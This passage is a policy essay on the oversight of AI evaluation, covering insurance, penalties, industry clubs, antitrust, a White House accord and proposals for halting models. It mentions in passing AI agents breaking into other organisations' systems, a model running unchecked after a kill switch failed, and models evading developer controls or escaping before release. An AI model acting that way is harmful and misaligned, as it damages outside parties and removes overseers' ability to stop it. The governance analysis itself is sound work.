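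A donor several steps removed has less influence over an evaluator than a client who signs its contract. Shared funding matters more when one evaluator checks another. If both rely on the same few donors and hire from the same circle, they are more likely to miss the same things. A group with different funders, such as a university group or a government laboratory, should therefore repeat some of the work. The results would be better evidence about METR's reliability than another diagram of its donors.

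### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would give the monitor a reason to be strict. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises bills in which developers would typically choose and pay their own licensed auditors. Such an auditor may keep a client by overlooking a danger. The paper would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay people the developer harmed, so overlooking a danger could lose it money.

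For ordinary losses, insurers have a good reason to pay for monitoring. Suppose a developer's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The insurer would pay an average of $20 million a year. If a $4 million inspection leads to changes that halve the chance, the insurer saves an average of $10 million a year. The insurer can also charge careless developers more, which gives them a reason to improve even if nobody publishes a report.

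Now suppose the same developer also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. The average loss to society is $500 million a year. But if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the average loss to the insurer is only 0.1% × $1 billion = $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Its incentive is therefore one five-hundredth of what society would want. A higher limit helps, but no insurer can pay more than it owns, and the worst disasters might leave no survivors to file a claim.

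Insurers usually cope with large risks by covering many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. This is much harder with AI because there are only a few leading developers, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses in the same week. Insurers also have little history from which to calculate premiums. Koivula and Tlaie, who favour discounts for developers that pass credible assessments, concede that the global nature of AI risks makes this difficult. Fathom notes that insurers have little basis even for covering evaluators against claims over their own work, because it is unclear who is liable when a model that passed an evaluation later causes harm.

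Liability law also limits how much monitoring insurers will do, because they lose money only on harm for which a court would make the developer pay. If victims can't prove which model hurt them, or the law shields the developer, the insurer has no reason to monitor for that harm. It may also prefer to keep bad findings private, because publishing them could help people sue its customer.

A government could cover losses above the insurer's limit, so nobody would have to promise money they didn't have. But taxpayers would then carry the catastrophic risk while the insurer kept inspecting for smaller ones. Compulsory insurance therefore suits incidents such as the intrusions of 2026, where an agent damages somebody's systems and the losses are large but an insurer can pay them. Where losses could exceed any insurer's capital, someone other than the insurer has to pay the monitor and decide what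 it looks for.

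## Assigning enforcement

The auditors in Gujarat measured pollution, but the regulator decided whether to close a factory. AI evaluation mostly has the same division of labour, because few monitors have any power over the companies they examine. METR can report that a developer's safeguards are weak, but it can't fine the developer or stop a release. Somebody else has to hold those powers and act on the findings.

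### Separating the finding from the penalty

American aviation deliberately separates monitoring from enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't order them. The Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules and can ground an aircraft. The board can therefore criticise the regulator as freely as it criticises an airline, and the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation it receives.

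Employees may also speak more openly to an evaluator who can't punish their company. A monitor that kept the fines it imposed would have a reason to report breaches that never happened. People who have spent weeks building a case also have trouble seeing its weaknesses. Contamination checks and similar evidence are noisy, so someone else should look for those weaknesses before anyone pays a fine.

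The main drawback of separating monitoring from enforcement is that the enforcer may not act on the monitor's findings. Suppose a monitor detects half of all breaches and the enforcer acts on 40% of the findings it receives. A developer then faces a penalty for only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of its breaches. The enforcer may not understand a technical report, or may wait for more certainty than any evaluator can offer. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants compulsory fixes and a "clear allocation of responsibilities", without which evaluation could become a box-ticking exercise.

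It would help to give the enforcer a deadline, like the one in aviation, for answering each finding in writing. If the enforcer missed it, the monitor could publish the finding. Minor breaches don't need separate bodies for monitoring and enforcement. If a leaderboard's operator finds that an entry doesn't match the released model, it can remove the score the same day and hear the developer's appeal later.

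### A ladder of penalties

For shared evaluation, the graduated sanctions of Ostrom's fifth principle might form a ladder with seven rungs:

| Penalty | Who can impose it | What it suits | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | An evaluator or the keeper of a test | A first breach that looks accidental | Nobody else learns about it |
| Voided score | The leaderboard's operator or the keeper of the test | A contaminated or mismatched entry | The developer loses only what the score was worth |
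| Suspended access | The same bodies | Repeated breaches of a test's rules | Readers lose an up-to-date ranking |
| Publication | An evaluator whose contract allows it; a government institute | A breach that customers or the public should know about | Confidentiality clauses and real secrets |
| Expulsion | A club of developers or, better, an independent panel | Persistent refusal to comply | Competition law; the expelled developer no longer answers to the club |
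| Fine | A court or government agency; a club, if its members have agreed by contract | A deliberate breach that made money | The maximum in the law or contract |
| Halt to release | The developer itself; a court or agency with legal authority | Danger to outsiders | The quality of the evidence; political misuse |

Long-lived commons tend to start with small penalties. Ostrom explained that a small fine is often enough because it reminds an offender that somebody is watching, while a large fine for a lapse in unusual circumstances causes resentment. Some breaches in AI evaluation are accidents too. OpenAI, for example, said the contamination of GPT-4's training data was accidental. A private warning also does little damage if the accusation is wrong.

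Heavier penalties matter even when nobody uses them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators can rely on persuasion in most cases because companies know that harsher measures may follow. Shared evaluation has few such measures available. A leaderboard can't fine anyone, and it can hardly expel a leading developer without harming itself. Suspending the developer for one release is a more believable threat, and it would take away the launch-day ranking that made cheating worthwhile.

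Test keepers who warn developers privately need a shared record of those warnings. Otherwise, three keepers could each warn the same developer without knowing that it is a repeat offender. They could deposit their warnings with a registry that keeps each developer's file sealed until a second breach.

For some breaches, enforcers should skip the milder sanctions. If an agent is breaking into other people's computers, someone has to stop it immediately, even if its developer has a clean record.

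### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer gains g by breaking a rule if nobody catches it. With probability q, someone catches and punishes the developer, which then loses the gain and pays a penalty s. On average, the breach is worth

(1 − q)g − qs,

while keeping the rule is worth zero. Breaking it therefore doesn't pay when

s ≥ g(1 − q)/q.

Suppose g is $50 million, perhaps from extra sales because a contaminated score puts the developer's model first at launch. If q is 20%, the penalty must reach $50 million × 0.8/0.2 = $200 million to deter the developer. A $1 million fine is enough only if q exceeds 50/51, or about 98%.

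| Chance of a penalty | Smallest penalty that deters a $50 million breach |
|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million |
| 20% | $200 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |
| 98% | about $1 million |

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) makes the general argument that the penalty for an offence must be heavier if the offence often goes undetected. It must be heavier still if the developer keeps its gain when caught, as it may if the sales have already happened. The penalty must then reach g/q, the gain divided by the chance of detection, which is $250 million when q is 20%. Since hardly anyone can impose such a penalty on an AI developer today, it is probably more practical to raise the chance of detection. Raising it from 20% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty by three quarters if the developer loses its gain when caught.

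This seems to conflict with starting with small penalties. A developer that expects only a warning for its first offence can break the rules once and keep the $50 million. Warnings therefore suit breaches that look accidental or gain the developer little, and a deliberate breach worth $50 million has to bring a penalty near the most severe available, even for a first offence.

Lost sales can count toward the penalty, along with fines. If publishing the breach costs the developer $150 million in sales, another $50 million is enough. But customers punish only the breaches they care about. They may leave a developer whose model leaks their files but stay with one whose safety tests were too easy, especially if the likely victims are strangers.

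Repeated dealings can also deter breaches. Suppose a developer's place in the shared arrangement is worth $20 million a year, starting next year. If the developer discounts future income at 10% a year, permanent expulsion costs it 20/0.1 = $200 million, just enough to deter the breach at a 20% chance of detection. If a race for customers leads it to discount at 25%, expulsion costs it only $80 million, so the breach becomes profitable.

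Wrong findings raise the necessary penalty, because a developer that might get punished anyway has less reason to comply. If an innocent developer faces the penalty with probability f, complying costs it fs on average, and the condition becomes

s ≥ g(1 − q)/(q − f).

With q at 20% and f at 5%, the penalty must reach about $267 million instead of $200 million. With f at 10%, it must reach $400 million, and an innocent developer can expect to lose $40 million. Once f is as high as q, no penalty works.

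A second check protects clean developers here too. In the earlier contamination example, a single check flagged 80% of guilty models and 10% of clean ones. If the enforcer punished everyone it flagged, a penalty of about $14 million would deter a $50 million breach, and a clean developer would lose $1.4 million on average. If the enforcer punished only developers whose models were flagged by two independent checks, it would catch 64% of guilty models and 1% of clean ones. The penalty would have to rise to about $29 million, but a clean developer's average loss would fall to $0.3 million.

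This analysis assumes that someone at the developer weighs the gain against the penalty. As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should break into Hugging Face. A penalty can still prevent some accidents by making precautions worth their cost, in which case g is the money a developer saves by skipping them. But a penalty does little to prevent a danger that nobody at the company has thought of.

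### Industry clubs with and without penalties

A group of companies can enforce rules without waiting for a law, and its members usually understand the work better than a regulator. The chemical industry tried this after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the late 1980s, the industry's American trade association required its members to commit to Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours. In its first decade, the programme had no explicit penalties for members that performed badly.

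In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Members reduced their emissions relative to the rest of their sector more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to earn it. Companies chose whether to join, so membership may not have caused the difference. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They still estimated that plants whose owners took part emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme.

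The same two researchers found a better result for accidents, which were considerably less common at participating plants. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the owner's property, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a club of AI developers might be reasonably good at preventing failures that hurt its members but bad at preventing those that hurt other people.

American nuclear operators founded a stricter industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO's inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO then presents the grades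 at a private meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's safer record in the 1980s, but INPO's inspections were backed by the regulator's power to close a plant. His book, a detailed case study, can't separate INPO's effect from the regulator's.

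Most nuclear operators were also local monopolies, so they could help one another run their plants safely without losing customers. AI developers compete with each other, so if Anthropic taught OpenAI how to pass a safety test sooner, Anthropic might face a stronger competitor the following month.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to these clubs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance, supports safety research and, under an agreement announced in 2025, lets members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. These are useful club goods, but the Forum doesn't publish inspections or grades of its members, or a scale of penalties, so it resembles the early Responsible Care much more than INPO. To be more like INPO, it would need inspectors with access to every member, a valuable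 benefit it could withhold from members that performed badly, and a regulator that could step in when a member ignored the Forum.

Who has the power to penalize members may also affect how well they obey. *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman, 2011) reports an experiment with 1,543 farmers from 50 cooperatives in Uganda. Farmers contributed to a common fund, and in some groups a single monitor, chosen by election or by lottery, could punish low contributors. Farmers contributed more under elected monitors, although both kinds of monitor had the same powers.

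AI developers might comply more readily with an enforcer they had helped to elect. An election suits breaches such as contamination, where the developers are both the offenders and the main victims. It works poorly for dangers to outsiders, because outsiders would have no vote and developers might elect someone lenient.

### When expulsion becomes a boycott

Competitors take a legal risk if they jointly suspend or expel a rival. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include group boycotts, where competitors jointly refuse to deal with a rival. An independent company that runs a leaderboard is usually free to choose its entrants, but the risk grows if several leading developers jointly decide whom it may admit.

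In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which concerned a purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member, the Supreme Court held that such an expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something businesses need in order to compete. A developer can easily do without a minor benchmark, but not a safety test that large customers or the government require before they buy a model. Letting rivals decide who can use a shared facility therefore becomes legally riskier as the facility becomes more important.

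A case from 1961 is closer to AI evaluation. Radiant Burners, which made gas heaters, complained that the gas industry's association had refused its product a seal of approval. The company said the association's tests weren't objective, that competitors influenced them, and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Two years later, in *Silver*, the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private wires to a dealer without telling the dealer why or holding a hearing.

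A club can reduce the risk by publishing objective criteria, telling the accused developer what the evidence is and letting it respond. It should also give the decision to people who don't work for competitors. Voiding a score is safer than expelling the developer because it removes the disputed result and leaves the developer free to compete. A fair procedure makes it harder to argue that the safety rule was a pretext, though it isn't a complete defence.

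An agreement to slow down is legally riskier than an agreement on how to test. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had prohibited its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is bad. Developers who agreed to delay better models because racing is dangerous would have to distinguish their case from that one.

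Chatbot subscribers have already sued over this issue. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they filed on September 18, days after the companies' leaders had publicly backed slower development. The subscribers will have to show an agreement. Leaders can lawfully hold the same opinion and jointly ask the government for a law, but their public statements can also be evidence of a deal. The White House Accord wouldn't protect the companies if they made such a deal at its regular meetings. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that said federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices.

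Dario Amodei begins his case for an exemption with this uncertainty. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law lets private plaintiffs who win recover three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer may veto even a harmless safety agreement. A developer that slows down alone also risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

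The argument against an exemption is that the companies asking for it would gain from less competition. Fladgate quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while they lobby for new regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to trusting the industry to police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow down. Amodei may have been sincere, but regulators have to plan for later executives who may use the same exemption for other purposes.

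Smaller measures could remove much of the uncertainty. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. A 2004 law lets standards organisations limit their liability to the actual loss if they notify the government of their work. It doesn't cover the companies that take part, which is another reason to put an independent body in charge of exclusion. A general exemption seems hard to justify when these options exist. A joint limit on the pace of development is the most difficult case for these measures, but a law requiring every developer to wait would achieve the same thing without an agreement between competitors.

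### What follows a breach of the White House Accord

The Accord's text gives the six companies that signed it no means of policing each other, although *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters when they signed, "They're going to be policing each other." Each company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", according to the wording reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each appoints its own internal team, partners with its own auditor and reports to a committee of its own board. The companies will meet to update their standards, but nothing in the text lets one company inspect another or read another's audit.

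Enforcement therefore stays inside each company. The internal team and the board committee both have to make sure the company fixes any problems found. The team consists of employees, who may find it hard to overrule their managers. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which no evaluator can do, but they also owe duties to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is delayed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the Accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

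In December the companies set dates for their promises:

| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own safety-monitoring team | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models | December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that those controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors, which the companies only "aim" to hold | January 2027 |

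Auditors may start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist, which is a little awkward. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarises a White House statement in which the companies also made their weakest promise about the board committee, which has more power than the internal team to insist on a fix.

Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a developer's monitoring misses a third of its AI agents. The auditor tells the board committee, which may order repairs. If the committee doesn't, the auditor can warn the public or the administration's task force only if its contract allows that. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and that Ferguson is one of its vice chairs. None of the published commitments gives the task force power to act on an audit. Rugaber and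 colleagues reported that Trump had also spoken of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but he did not say what it could do.

Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Accord carries no legal weight. Public promises can still have legal consequences, because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A developer that advertised an audit it never had would run a real risk of being sued, and Ferguson would be well placed to notice. But a developer that published an unfavorable audit and changed nothing would probably not have deceived anyone.

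In the deterrence condition, the Accord may raise q because more people will be looking, but it adds no formal penalty to s. The remaining penalty is mostly reputational, and an audit that stays with the board doesn't affect a company's reputation. A requirement to publish every finding that a company hasn't fixed within, say, 60 days would add publication to the ladder without a new law.

### Who may halt a model

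Only the developer can act fast enough in an emergency, and even then the mechanism may fail. Fladgate recounts an incident on September 20, 2026, in which an automatic kill switch didn't work and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A developer can also decide not to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Assigning enforcement is harder when an evaluator finds a danger and the developer disagrees.

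The American government has halted models once, in June 2026, by using export controls against Anthropic. Several proposals would create a power specifically for halting models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework Anthropic published that June. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* compares Anthropic's later draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI supports. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the relevant parts of Amodei's November plan.

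| Proposal | Who could halt a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | A government agency | The model poses an unacceptable risk |
| FRONTIER Act | The government | The model is too dangerous to deploy |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks | The model poses an imminent risk above a set level of harm |
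| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | The government, through a defined administrative process | Release, training or internal use poses an unacceptable risk to the public |

Anthropic's draft bill is the most detailed about the route from a finding to a halt. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, it would work like this:

1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers may pay them, but not according to the result.
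2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of the listed kinds tells the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. The department decides whether to ask the court for a suspension.
4. A judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., decides whether to order one.

The harm at stake must exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Anthropic told reporters that the bill contains sensible policies the company had advocated since June, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. But the June framework described an agency that could block or pull a model, and under the draft the agency can only go to court.

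There is a good argument for the judge, who would hear both sides. The June halt relied on export rules that weren't written for AI safety, and a government that can stop a product without explaining itself can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that under the draft no other federal agency or officer could halt a model's development or use, which would presumably prevent a repeat of June.

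The same clause creates a single point of failure. If the Commerce Department doesn't ask, whether from caution, lack of skill or political favour, nobody else in the federal government can act. A safer version would let a second institution, such as an independent audit body, bring the case when the department declines to.

The draft's word "imminent" may matter more than its $1 billion threshold. Suppose an evaluator believes a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that would cost $100 billion. A four-week halt that gave the developer time to remove the danger would prevent an expected $1 billion in losses, far more than the $400 million it would cost the developer. But a judge might not call a 1% chance imminent, particularly if nobody could name an attacker. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually find risks like this one, because they test what a model could do and know little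 about who is planning to use it. Business Today notes that none of the recent incidents caused destruction worth billions, so the draft might not have allowed a halt after any of them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a broader standard. The government could also block training and internal use, which matters because a model can escape or attack other systems before its release. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, of the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, replies that the science of risk is too weak to avoid contested judgments, but would rather have a government make them than have companies judge their own products. Lifland's preference seems right, as long as the government has to publish its reasons and a court can review them quickly.

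In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that tests and audits have no enforcement behind them, and says Anthropic should explain how to provide it. A developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. Amodei's plan does keep one penalty outside the audit system, since companies that comply with the new rules would still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability raises s, but it applies only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

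Amodei also proposes a halt that requires no finding of danger. A developer with a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could lengthen the period. This reverses the burden of proof in the draft bill, which lets a model run until someone proves it dangerous. Lifland's group estimates, with great uncertainty, that applying such a wait to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

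Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait on its own. A developer would gain much more by cheating on a longer compulsory wait, because every week of early use could give it a lead over its competitors. Customers and rivals couldn't tell whether a developer was already using the model internally. An evaluator would need the developer's internal logs to find out.

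## Dividing the work between levels

Anthropic's draft bill would let only one federal department ask for a halt. But Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits, the European Union can demand documents from the same companies, and Australia is planning its own regulator. A developer may soon answer to five or six authorities for a single model. Somebody has to decide which of them writes the tests, which runs them and which punishes a breach. In the 1960s, political scientists and economists studied a similar problem, how to divide public services among local governments.

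### Fitting the public body to the problem

In 1961, many American reformers thought large cities had too many governments. One metropolitan area might contain dozens of municipalities, counties and water districts, and the reformers wanted to merge them into a single authority. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* that different services suit organisations of different sizes. A body is about the right size for a job when its boundaries take in the people the problem affects. A neighbourhood can look after its own playground, but it can't do much about smog that drifts across a whole region. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called an area with many formally independent centres of decision-making "polycentric".

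Having many centres doesn't guarantee good results. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, listed three conditions for such a system to work efficiently:

- The size of each public body matches how far the effects of its work reach.
- The bodies cooperate on jobs that benefit them all.
- Somebody can settle conflicts between them.

He denied that overlap is always wasteful, since the FBI doesn't necessarily duplicate the work of local police. He also admitted that the 1961 paper had seriously neglected the general rules under which independent bodies operate. AI evaluation has the same gap today, with many centres but few rules that all of them accept, and no court or panel that could settle a dispute between, say, an American and a European evaluator.

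Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the theory on police forces in the 1970s. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods on several measures. But metropolitan areas did better when only a few organisations supplied specialised services such as radio communications and crime laboratories. Looking back in 2010, she concluded that complexity in metropolitan government isn't the same as chaos. She also warned that handing a resource to the government, privatising it and decentralising it can all fail.

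Searching a leaderboard for odd scores is somewhat like patrolling a neighbourhood, since both need local knowledge and frequent attention. Testing models for biological weapons risks is more like running a crime laboratory, with expensive staff and equipment that sit idle between cases. The comparison is only suggestive, because a police force serves the people around it, while an AI model can hurt people anywhere.

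Elinor Ostrom's eighth principle, nested enterprises, is to organise governance in layers. Farmers in the old Spanish irrigation systems organised themselves at three or four levels, because neighbours who share a ditch have different problems from villages that share a river. Garrido-Merchán treats this as the principle that lets a small commons grow into a larger system. In a nested system, larger bodies oversee smaller ones, whereas bodies in a polycentric system can be equals. AI governance needs some of both, since states are part of a country but countries such as Britain and Australia have no authority over each other.

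A rule imposed at a higher level can also weaken cooperation at a lower one. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) had Colombian villagers play a game about harvesting from a forest. In five villages, the players could talk between rounds. In five others, the experimenters imposed the ideal harvest as a limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in each round and a penalty for exceeding it. Players under the rule took more than those who could talk. Talking may account for much of the difference, but the result still suggests a risk in replacing developers' own arrangements with a law the government rarely enforces.

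### Matching those who pay with those who benefit

Olson (1969) applied similar reasoning to money in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*. As *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* restates it, the area that benefits from a public programme should match the territory of the government that runs and pays for it. If the benefits spill over the border, the government ignores their value to outsiders and provides too little of the programme.

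Suppose an audit programme costs $10 million a year and prevents an average of $100 million of harm, spread evenly across the American population. About 4% of Americans live in Illinois, so the state would gain roughly $4 million. Illinois taxpayers would lose about $6 million if they funded the whole programme, although the country would gain $90 million. A state can avoid this problem by making developers pay for the audits.

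The same problem arises between countries. The United States has about the same share of the world's population as Illinois has of the American population. If a catastrophe would hurt people everywhere, even the American government has too little reason to pay for preventing it.

A territory can also be too big. If a whole country's taxpayers had to pay to prevent cheating on a leaderboard, most of the benefit would go to a few developers and their customers. Those developers should pay for it themselves, through a pool or an entry fee.

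*Fiscal Equivalence*, an article on police and courts, warns that when people don't benefit equally from a justice system, a government can easily produce too much enforcement, and officials may start using it to raise revenue. A small jurisdiction with no AI companies of its own might be tempted to fine foreign developers heavily, since its voters would enjoy the money and bear few of the costs. Developers would then need somewhere outside that jurisdiction to appeal.

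### Placing each task

These ideas suggest a procedure for assigning six tasks: writing tests, running them, keeping secrets, investigating, punishing and hearing appeals. For each task, ask three questions:

1. **How far does the harm spread if somebody does this badly?** Rule out any body whose members or territory leave out most of the people affected.
2. **Who holds the information, or could get it quickly?** Rule out the rest.
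3. **Who has the legal force the task needs?** Writing a test needs none. Voiding a score needs only a contract, but a fine usually needs a law.

The task should then go to the lowest level that passes all three. A body close to the problem usually knows more and acts faster, and its mistakes affect fewer people. If none of the bodies passes, the options are to give one of them what it lacks or to split the task.

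Applied to two cases, the procedure gives very different results:

| Task | Somebody leaks secret test questions | A developer finds a dangerous capability before release |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | The keeper of the test | A national institute, with experts it has cleared |
| Running them | The keeper, then a second evaluator with different questions | The institute and the developer together |
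| Keeping secrets | The keeper | The institute, which shares only what other institutes need |
| Investigating | The developer's internal audit, then an outside auditor | A national regulator, with the institute's advice |
| Punishing | The keeper, by voiding scores; a court if somebody broke the law | A national regulator or court |
| Hearing appeals | A panel independent of the keeper and of rival developers | A higher national court, partly in private |

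If a contractor sends 200 secret questions to a friend at a developer, the keeper can deal with most of the harm by correcting the ranking, because all readers, wherever they live, rely on the same one. The keeper also has the questions and the scores, and its entry rules let it void a result. It therefore passes all three tests for most of the tasks.

The keeper of the shared infrastructure can't investigate well, because the evidence is in the developer's emails and training records. The developer's internal auditors can get these quickly, but they might prefer to find nothing, so an outsider should check their work. The keeper also shouldn't judge appeals against its own decisions. Governments need to act only if somebody has committed an offence, such as stealing trade secrets.

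Suppose that three weeks before a release, an American developer's test suggests that its model could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. The potential harm is a reason to involve a world body, since an epidemic could reach every country, but no world body has the model, secret information about likely attackers, or authority over the developer. A state like Illinois has authority over companies that do business there but normally lacks the secret information. The British institute may have that information, but it has no power over what an American company does in California.

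No single body passes all three tests, so the task has to be split. The American federal government should investigate and decide whether to order a halt, because it has the information and can acquire the legal authority. It should also have to warn other governments, whose citizens are in danger but have no vote in the United States. A summary may be enough for those governments to prepare.

### What each level can check and impose

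Several of these levels already exist, with unequal powers:

| Level | What it can check | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's internal audit | In principle, anything inside the company | Nothing itself, but the board can order changes |
| California | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | Civil penalties, if the attorney general sues |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Fines |
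| EU AI Office | Documents, incident reports and the models themselves | Fines, and limits on a model within the EU |
| Australia's planned regulator | Safety frameworks, independent evaluations and incident reports | Penalties, not yet specified |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Methods of evaluation | Nothing |

An internal audit department examines a company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the department's possible work into three layers, which are the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and the company's decision-making. Checks on a model go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Checks on decision-making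 stay current longest and disrupt releases least, but they reveal less about what the model can do. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance yet covered developers' decision-making or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

Internal auditors are well placed to handle the first stage of an investigation, when someone has to secure the logs before they disappear. Gomez and colleagues also consider having the company employ a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, which would make the audit department somewhat more independent without requiring the company to disclose all its secrets to outsiders.

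**American states.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, where customers and rivals can't see them. The law also protects whistleblowers.

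New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A developer active in both states will have to investigate fast enough to meet New York's stricter deadline, which will in practice shape its procedures everywhere.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would arrive after about three releases. Yearly audits can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they are too infrequent to catch a dangerous model before release. Connecticut is starting smaller,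 with a pilot for independent verification organisations (government-licensed private auditors).

The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike its Code of Practice. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models or appoint experts to do so, fine the companies, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Code's eighth commitment requires developers that sign the Code to assign responsibility for checking their own risk management and to report the results to their board or an equivalent body. The European level therefore relies on developers' internal checks, as nested governance should, and the Commission can use its legal powers if those checks fail.

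The AI Office can keep a model off the European market, but it has much less control over what a developer does with the same model on its own computers in California.

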